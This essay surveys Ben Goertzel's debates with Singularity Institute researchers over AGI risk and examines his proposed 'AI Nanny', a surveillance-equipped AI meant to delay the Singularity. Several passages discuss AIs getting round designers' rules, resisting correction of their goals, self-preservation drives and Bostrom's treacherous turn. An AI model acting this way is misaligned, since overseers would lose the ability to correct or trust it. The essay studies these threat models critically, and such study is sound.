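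The institute had not proved this, and Goertzel complained that it had not written the argument down in one place. When he asked for it, people told him to read Yudkowsky's blog posts long and hard. A LessWrong reader eventually gave a short version in the comments on the 2012 dialogue. The reader wrote that an AGI would become immensely powerful very quickly, and that its goals would become permanently fixed in the process. Pursuing any fixed goals with that much power would be disastrous unless they included everything people value. An AI would not arrive at human values by itself, so somebody would have to program them in precisely.

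The reader thought that only the rapid rise to power was speculative. Goertzel largely accepted the rapid rise, since he had argued that an intelligence explosion was probable, but he rejected the rest.

He doubted that an AGI's goals would become fixed. He argued that explicitly working out how to reach a goal takes a great deal of computation, so a real mind would also depend on unconscious processes that interact with the world. Its goals might then drift. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this.

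He also did not think anyone had to specify human values exactly. He wanted to build a mind with a roughly human-like architecture and goals that looked friendly, but more inclined than people are to act rationally on those goals. He then wanted to raise it with care and make it part of society. He expected OpenCog to begin as something like a childlike idiot savant and to learn how to treat people much as children learn to.

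The institute usually argued that human values would not appear by themselves because a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. Anna Salamon of the institute made this argument in 2010 in a guest lecture for a course on the Singularity that Goertzel and his father were teaching at Rutgers University. Goertzel answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. By his account, Salamon then retreated to saying that the risk was at least above zero and that with such high stakes it was better to be safe than sorry. This exasperated him because she had begun by saying that humanity's destruction was almost certain. He had had the same exchange with Yudkowsky, Anissimov and several others.

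Goertzel was right that the argument about random minds cannot support near-certainty. But his reply works only if designers can reliably produce the kind of mind they intend. Even deliberate design can fail if few of the possible results are safe. The danger depends on what share of the minds people might actually build would be safe and how accurately designers can aim for those minds, and neither side had an estimate of either.

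The 2010 essay also argued against waiting. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a later debate on the podcast Doom Debates, host Liron Shapira read out a passage where Goertzel says that anyone who avoids creating beneficial AGI because of speculative worries is "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases and extend life. If the AGI turns out to be beneficial, delay does mean that some people die who could have been saved, but an AGI that killed everyone would kill those people too.

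### Goertzel and Anissimov

On 20 April 2011, h+ published "Mitigating the Risks of Artificial Superintelligence", Goertzel's interview with Anissimov. Anissimov thought people badly underestimate what superintelligence would mean because they imagine humans are close to the upper limit of intelligence. In his view, we are among the least intelligent species that could have started a civilisation. A reader objected that he was generalising from one example. Another replied that earlier human species, which never started a civilisation, were examples too.

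Goertzel agreed with Anissimov that there is room for intelligence above the human level. He later told Shapira that the point was hardly worth debating, because nobody would conclude that a cheetah runs as fast as physics allows.

Anissimov also asked whether one would rather base an AI on Hitler or on Gandhi. He was assuming that an AI's starting character matters, and Goertzel had no reason to dispute this, since he planned to raise an AGI like a child. One reader thought the question made the danger look too small, because an AI modelled on Hitler would at least be recognisably human, whereas a failed design might resemble nothing that has ever lived.

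They disagreed mainly over whether a good starting character would be enough without a rigorous theory behind it. Anissimov did not think so, and he challenged Goertzel's confidence that he could design a safe AI Nanny. After the 2010 essay, Anissimov had told Goertzel that he would write a systematic argument for the Scary Idea, but Goertzel reported that he had not done so by March 2012.

### Goertzel and Muehlhauser

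Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, took up the argument in January 2012. He and Goertzel wrote to each other until May, and Muehlhauser posted the exchange on LessWrong in two parts. It is also the longest chapter in Goertzel's *Between Ape and Artilect*, at 42 pages.

They began by agreeing that AGI would probably arrive this century and transform the world. They also agreed that it might be the best thing ever to happen to humanity or might destroy it, and that a good outcome would take careful effort.

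Muehlhauser suspected that their deeper disagreement was about how to reason. He wanted people and AIs to follow the laws of logic, probability theory and decision theory as closely as they could. Goertzel used probability theory in OpenCog but objected to treating it as the only correct method. Cox's axioms, a standard justification for it, assume that every way of reaching a conclusion gives it the same probability, which only a mind with unlimited computing power could guarantee. Muehlhauser replied that finite minds can still approximate the ideal, and that science succeeded because it did so better than faith or tradition. Goertzel answered that no theorem shows that approximating it is the best use of limited computing power.

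Goertzel also said he strongly suspected that precognition and extrasensory perception are real. Several LessWrong readers held this against him, and one asked whether it was also a reason to be less confident in the intelligence explosion. His view of psychic phenomena has no bearing on the argument about AGI, which rests on reasons anyone can check.

The discussion of goals was more useful. Goertzel imagined a superintelligence whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He called this goal stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards, and that a machine with that goal would have no reason to give it up. Goertzel then clarified that an intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with this goal if it could interact freely with the world and revise its highest goals in the light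 of experience.

*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* discussed Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. Goertzel granted that this might be true but did not see why it mattered. He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the actual world, particular levels of intelligence tend to go with particular kinds of goals. He doubted, for example, that a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would keep such an idiotic goal once it was connected to the world.

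A reader replied that pi was a terrible example, because intelligent people happily spend their careers on it. Those people also have friends and children, so they are poor evidence for a mind that wants nothing else. Another reader argued more convincingly that nobody knew which goals are compatible with superhuman intelligence, so nobody had grounds for expecting good ones, and the burden of proof lay on people who thought intelligence would bring them. A third pointed out that nobody would fund a machine with a silly goal. That makes a universe of Mickey Mouse molecules less likely, but this reader thought we might get one full of money or national security instead.

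The two sides disagreed partly because they imagined different kinds of machine. As one LessWrong reader saw it, the institute pictured an AGI as a computer program that carries out its goals literally, while Goertzel pictured something partly like a person, and a person can come to find an old ambition foolish. But another reader noted that an AI could be a person without having human values.

Muehlhauser relied on an argument by Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whom Goertzel also interviewed for his series. Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would share certain "basic drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves, keep their goals and acquire resources, because these help with almost any goal. Goertzel thought this would be true of separate AIs competing for resources but not of what he called a mindplex, a network of minds less distinct from each other than people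 are. A reader objected that the argument does not depend on competition, because an AI that wants anything can expect to get more of it later if it becomes more intelligent.

That answers Goertzel's point about competition but not his other objection. Even if a strategy helps with a wide range of goals, engineers can build AIs that don't follow it. Muehlhauser replied that a superhuman AI would get around any rules its designers added separately from its goals. He may well have been right about such rules, in which case designers would have to put the restraint into the goals themselves. Friendly AI research was meant to find out whether they could do that reliably.

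Muehlhauser conceded more than any of his colleagues had. He said publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had yet published a formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the arguments. At the end, Goertzel similarly admitted that he had a strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but could rationally defend only the claim that it might.

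Neither man could therefore show that the outcome he expected was more than plausible. Goertzel thought this favoured him, because in a modern democracy a rough intuition is enough to start a project, while stopping somebody else's takes a very strong argument or a lot of hysteria. This is a fair description of politics, but a weak reason to go ahead with something he admitted he could not show to be safe.

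### De Garis and Wallach

Hugo de Garis, a researcher on artificial brains, expected people to fight each other over AGI. Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* credits him with the term "Artilect War", where an artilect is a machine of godlike intelligence. In his scheme, Cosmists want to build artilects, Terrans want to prevent this because they fear extinction, and Cyborgists hope to avoid the choice by becoming artilects themselves. He and Goertzel discussed the Cyborgists' hope in "Will There be Cyborgs?". Goertzel later told Shapira that de Garis believed advanced computing could make a grain of sand vastly more intelligent than the whole human species. If so, a Cyborgist who added even a grain of such machinery would be almost entirely machine, and Terrans would have as much to fear from him as from an artilect.

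Wendell Wallach, who studies how machines might make moral decisions, doubted that intelligence and morality could be separated so easily. In the extract from his h+ interview in *Wallach in H+ Magazine* (2011), he suspects that robots without bodily emotions or conscious awareness would fail to deal well with people in complex situations, and would be less intelligent in that sense. Such robots could still be dangerous. GPT-4.5's success in a five-minute Turing test suggests that a machine can get further by imitation than he expected, though a five-minute chat is not a very complex situation.

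### The dispute since 2025

Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic. In his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he no longer sets out to build a Friendly AI. The book's thesis, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, is that a superintelligence made by anyone with anything remotely like current techniques would kill everyone. The book also partly answers Goertzel's old complaint. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) oppose the argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, but they agree that the book comes closer than anything else to a standard case for it.

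Goertzel's position has hardly changed. He replied in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, which he said reached largely the same conclusion as the 2010 essay, and again objected that nobody is going to build a random mind. He also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible, but one of his readers pointed out that their book's claim is limited to current techniques.

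He now cites large language models as evidence that intelligence and values are connected in practice. Developers can influence the models' behaviour through training, so he concludes that machines can learn values. This gives some support to his plan to raise an AGI well, but none to the idea that intelligence brings good values with it, because training could presumably instil bad ones too. He adds that mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles. A LessWrong reader had answered that kind of argument in 2012, arguing that humans are friendlier than chimpanzees but less friendly than bonobos, so kindness does not simply rise with intelligence.

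In the debate with Shapira, after the book came out, Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading" but granted that its weakest form is probably true. Asked for the probability of doom, he said that nobody could estimate it rationally and offered pi per cent, because pi is a nice number.

He has worked out a mathematical argument that an AGI that starts out compassionate, and has the right architecture, will probably stay compassionate as it modifies itself. He has tried and failed to find a similar argument that a nasty AGI would become kind. In 2012 he expected a superintelligence to drift away from goals he considered stupid. He still thinks an unkind AGI might improve, but he no longer relies on that. His argument that good values would last is close to the one Yudkowsky sketched for h+ in 2010.

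This makes the motives of the first builders very important, and Goertzel worries that they will be thinking about their own wealth and power. Even so, he told Shapira that he would double the speed of everybody's research if he could, because he expects his own team to reach AGI first. He forecasts human-level AGI by 2029 and something significantly superhuman six to twelve months later, which would leave very little time to correct a mistake.

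## The AI Nanny: a limited AI to delay the Singularity

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed building a mildly superhuman AI to delay the Singularity for up to 200 years. It would protect people from themselves and their technology while they worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted. A year earlier, he had argued that speculative worries should not delay beneficial AGI. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank where he was a fellow, reprinted the h+ essay on 5 September 2011.

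Goertzel disliked the idea. He wrote that he hated bosses and bureaucracies, wanted the Singularity "yesterday", and had come round to the Nanny gradually and reluctantly. He described the essay as a "call to brains", meaning that he wanted people to analyse the proposal and look for better ones before anybody built anything.

### The alternatives he rejected

Kurzweil had proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up selected dangerous lines of research while continuing with the rest. Goertzel doubted that governments could enforce it, because regulators were slow and unsophisticated and advancing technology let people cause more destruction with less money, education and intelligence. Kurzweil admitted that deciding exactly what to give up was the hardest part but thought it could be done, while Goertzel thought it would take something like an AI Nanny.

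The computer scientist Bill Joy and the environmental writer Bill McKibben wanted a much broader halt. Goertzel complained that they said little about how to achieve it. If the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he wrote, China and Russia would most likely see an economic and political opportunity and carry on.

Goertzel admitted that Yudkowsky's Friendly AI would be the best outcome if anybody could build it, but nobody knew how. Yudkowsky had also suggested a specialised AI that would work out a combined value system from the values and aspirations of all human beings. Goertzel thought that these ideas needed astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science, whereas human-level AI and synthetic organisms might need only moderate ones, in which case the dangerous technologies would arrive first. He was also unwilling to welcome humanity's replacement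 by machines, as de Garis did.

### The design

The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps as far above us as we are above apes. It would have access to powerful online and physical surveillance systems all over the world. It would control a huge number of robots and be connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automated systems in homes and other buildings. It would choose the actions it calculated would best achieve a set of explicit goals written in advance by its programmers.

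Goertzel wanted the Nanny to be strongly inhibited from changing those goals and from rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would have to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, housing and computers. It would also have to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would have to listen to thoughtful people who suggested it was misinterpreting its goals. Within 200 years it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel did not say this successor must also be friendly, although the purpose of the delay was to find out how to build a friendly one.

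He chose the name because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. He also compared the AI Nanny to government, which he considered offensive but necessary. People in the Stone Age had managed without government because they were few and had no very dangerous technology. He thought technology was now creating both the need for a Nanny and the means to build one.

### The five premises

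Goertzel rested the case on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and prevent disasters.
4. A Nanny is significantly easier to create than a technology with a predictably high probability of launching a full positive Singularity.
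5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

He considered the first four likely but uncertain. He marked the fifth as normative, meaning that it is a value judgement.

Goertzel's argument that rival powers would exploit a halt is plausible, and supporters of a halt have struggled with how to enforce one. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, from the 2023 debate about pausing AI, quotes the view that nobody at the time could monitor an immediate pause, "much less enforce" it. But a halt is the most extreme form of restraint, and the fact that it is impractical does not rule out slower development.

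Several proposals from 2026 would leave the task of restraining AI to people and governments. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing. Governments could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay that recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that developing superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Amodei opposes a general pause, and none of these plans would stop technology altogether, so they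 don't contradict Goertzel's premise that a halt is impossible. But they weaken his argument, because he concluded from that premise that a machine guardian was needed without considering a shorter delay that people might enforce themselves, though nobody has yet shown that they can.

The premise about growing damage is harder to test. Goertzel asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists working with terrorists, using first current technology and then the technology of a couple of decades later. Goertzel (2015) was more careful in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of that name. He noted that biological weapons had done limited harm partly because wind, rain and sun disperse or destroy the toxins, and that nobody knew whether attack or defence would advance faster. The danger depends on which advances faster as well as on how much damage an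 attacker could do in theory. AI fits the premise only partly, since developing the strongest models still takes enormous data centres, though a small group might misuse a model that somebody else has built.

Those data centres also make it easier to monitor AI development than Goertzel expected. He worried that intelligence agencies already collected far more video and audio than they could usefully examine. That is a good reason to want better analysis software, but the software need not have its own goals or command robots. He relied on David Brin's *The Transparent Society* to argue that everyone would soon be able to see what everyone else was doing. If so, dangerous projects would be easier to find, though people might still not understand what they saw.

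Whether a permanent restraint would be bad is a value judgement that evidence about technology cannot settle. Someone who put humanity's survival above everything else might accept all of Goertzel's predictions and still want the Nanny to stay for good. His conclusion also depends on the judgement that the added safety would be worth the loss of freedom and privacy. He granted that the arrangement was "odious" and asked critics to name a realistic alternative that was less so.

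### Would a safe Nanny be easier to build?

According to a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a Friendly AI. If they were right, the plan loses most of its appeal, because Goertzel proposed the Nanny as something people could build before they knew how to build a Friendly AI.

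Goertzel's own list of goals gives their objection considerable support. One rule bars the Nanny from doing what a strong majority of people would oppose. The Nanny could not hold a referendum before every action, so it would have to predict what billions of people would think of plans they had never heard of. Their answers might depend on how the plan was described and how well they understood its consequences. This is a smaller version of Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine combine humanity's values, which Goertzel called extremely speculative. Even deciding what counts as "involuntary death" would require difficult judgements, for instance when a severely depressed patient refuses treatment.

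The Nanny's goals would also have to last. When people asked Goertzel why it would not decide to become a dictator, he replied that the saying about power corrupting describes human psychology, and that an AI with an architecture built to pursue certain goals has no automatic reason to change them. This answer is reasonable but hard to reconcile with what he told the Singularity Institute in 2010, when he expected the goals of a real mind to drift. He had also named OpenCog as one of the systems suitable for turning into a Nanny, but in 2015 he wrote that formal goals would only guide OpenCog and that its other processes could lead it to redefine them.

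Goertzel also could not guarantee that people would be able to correct a mistake. Critics pointed out that nobody can specify such goals precisely, and that a machine determined to keep its goals would resist its makers' attempts to adjust them. Goertzel called this a tough problem without a perfect solution. His safeguard was to instruct the Nanny to be open-minded about misinterpretation, but he admitted that it might misinterpret that instruction too. He replied only "Oops" to the suggestion that somebody might notice a fatal flaw soon after switching the Nanny on.

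Goertzel did recommend getting to know the system before giving it much power. That would catch some errors, but not what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its real goals once it is strong. Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely and suggested studying it in AIs less intelligent than people. Such experiments could be useful, but the builders of a Nanny would still have to extrapolate from weaker machines to one that controls the world.

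The Nanny would avoid one of the hardest parts of Friendly AI, preserving its goals while making itself vastly more intelligent, because it would be forbidden to improve itself that quickly. Goertzel found wholly implausible a suggestion that a Nanny would be harder to build than a self-improving Friendly AI. In their April 2011 h+ dialogue, Anissimov challenged Goertzel's certainty that he could design a properly functioning Nanny. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* agreed with this challenge, but thought that building a Nanny would probably take less understanding than building a Friendly AI whose goals stayed stable as it modified itself.

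So a Nanny may well be easier to build, as the premise states. But the premise compares a Nanny of unspecified reliability with a technology that has a predictably high chance of producing a good Singularity. A machine with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots would also need a predictably high chance of behaving well. If both must meet the same standard, the Nanny keeps its advantage on self-improvement but loses much of its other advantages. Nobody knows whether the remaining advantage would save enough time to build a safe Nanny before somebody builds a dangerous AGI.

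The Nanny's intelligence adds to the difficulty. Goertzel expected it to recognise dangerous inventions as easily as a bright person could supervise the projects of a room full of chimps. But chimps could not check whether their supervisor had understood their wishes, and people might be similarly unable to check whether a Nanny had understood theirs.

Goertzel separated the difficulty of building an AGI from the difficulty of "nannifying" it. On the first, he cited the AGI-09 survey as evidence that many researchers expected success within decades. He thought nannifying would be fairly easy with systems that contain explicit goals, such as OpenCog, MicroPsi and LIDA, but might be harder with a close imitation of the human brain whose designers only weakly understood how it worked. He expected the explicit-goal approach to prevail. Today's leading models don't imitate the brain, but they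 also lack a readable list of goals, so by his reasoning they would be difficult to nannify.

### Power, rivals and world government

Omohundro's argument about basic AI drives was a problem for the plan. Here too Goertzel replied that it applied only to AIs in competition, and the Nanny would have no equals unless somebody got a rival past its defences or it met aliens. His reply does not remove the problem, because he wanted to build in much of the behaviour that Omohundro feared. The Nanny would protect its goals, stay more powerful than anybody else and suppress technologies that threatened it. This might be useful if its other goals were good, but people would have great trouble removing it if those goals were wrong.

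Omohundro had a similar plan. In July 2011 his website, Self-Aware Systems (2011), described limited, safe systems that would help design more powerful safe infrastructure, probably including a global "immune system" against accidents and malicious machines. These early systems would also help people model human values and design goals for later AIs, which is the problem Goertzel's Nanny was meant to give people time to solve.

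One reader of the Nanny essay thought the Nanny would come too late. The reader's concern was that several AGIs, some of them warlike, might reach human level at about the same time, and the Nanny would not necessarily be the strongest. Goertzel later gave a reason to take this concern seriously when he argued in his 2015 review that, in a struggle among AGIs, those free to create successors very different from themselves would probably beat those that insisted on keeping their goals. The Nanny would have to keep its goals, so it would need to arrive first and stop every serious rival.

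Goertzel conceded that installing the Nanny would require something close to a world government. Either one party would impose it on everyone else, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He thought cooperation would become easier once leaders understood the risks, and believed that the world was moving towards unity "in fits and starts". But he had rejected a halt because he thought rival states would not cooperate. A Nanny has one advantage over a halt, since governments would need to agree only once and the machine would then enforce the agreement. They would still have to agree on its goals and trust one another while building it, which might be harder than agreeing to slow down.

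Critics also worried that the developers would secretly program the Nanny to obey them. Goertzel suggested that they would be afraid to, because anyone who suspected a secret password might capture and torture them to get it. Honest developers would face the same danger, since they could not easily prove that no password existed. His better answer was an open, international and democratic project, although its openness would also let rivals learn how to build an AGI.

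### After 200 years

Asked what would happen when the Nanny's term ended, Goertzel said he had no idea and that this was "the whole point". People would have had two centuries of protected research to find out what was possible. For himself, he wanted many copies, some remaining much as he was and others gradually merging with extremely powerful AIs.

If the hard problems were still unsolved, he suggested running the Nanny for another couple of centuries or giving it a more sophisticated condition for handing over power. This conflicts with his design, because the original Nanny would already have orders to surrender control by the deadline and be strongly inhibited from changing them. Its makers would have to allow for an extension from the start.

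He was less bothered by the opposite case, in which people learned to build a Friendly AI after 20 years. He accepted that they might have to wait another 180, but they would be healthy and comfortable in the meantime. The wait seems unnecessary, since he had asked for a handover *within* 200 years. He called the number arbitrary, and a condition based on evidence that the successor was safe would make more sense than a date. That condition would require the Nanny, or somebody else, to recognise a Friendly AI.

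### Later versions, and what Goertzel thinks now

The academic version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* (Goertzel, 2012). The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that if no Singularity happened in the next few centuries, the most likely reason would be "motivational defeaters", meaning that people or human-level AIs might decide not to create anything far more intelligent. The paper presented the Nanny as one plausible way this could happen. Its abstract is closer to a forecast than to the h+ essay's appeal, since it says that humanity "may find" a Nanny desirable as protection against other technologies. It also allows for a Nanny that prevents the Singularity "eternally", which the 2011 essay's fifth premise had ruled out.

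Goertzel was also working on other approaches. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, February 2012) argued that there were options besides throttling AGI and plunging ahead recklessly. His 2015 review still defended an "AGI Nanny". He acknowledged that it would be a kind of police state, but thought that compassionate ethics and material abundance would make it very different from past ones. He wrote that the argument was "certainly not bulletproof", but considered its holes fewer and smaller than those in Bostrom's case for slowing AGI down. He also thought that something like a Nanny might emerge partly by itself, as people used AI to watch one another across the internet.

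Goertzel is not known to have withdrawn the proposal, but his recent views are hard to reconcile with it. In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he called halting development "next to impossible by this point" and favoured open AGI projects with many participants, fearing that regulation would give control to a small elite. He told Shapira that a benevolent, democratic world government deciding how fast AGI should progress was a pleasant idea for science fiction. That rules out creating a Nanny through cooperation, and creating one without it would give one group the kind of power he now warns against.

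Goertzel also told Shapira that the greatest danger would come between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, while governments and other groups tried to use such machines against each other. The Nanny would keep the world at that intermediate level for up to two centuries. In 2011 he thought a single guardian could make this period safe, but he now hopes to get through it quickly.
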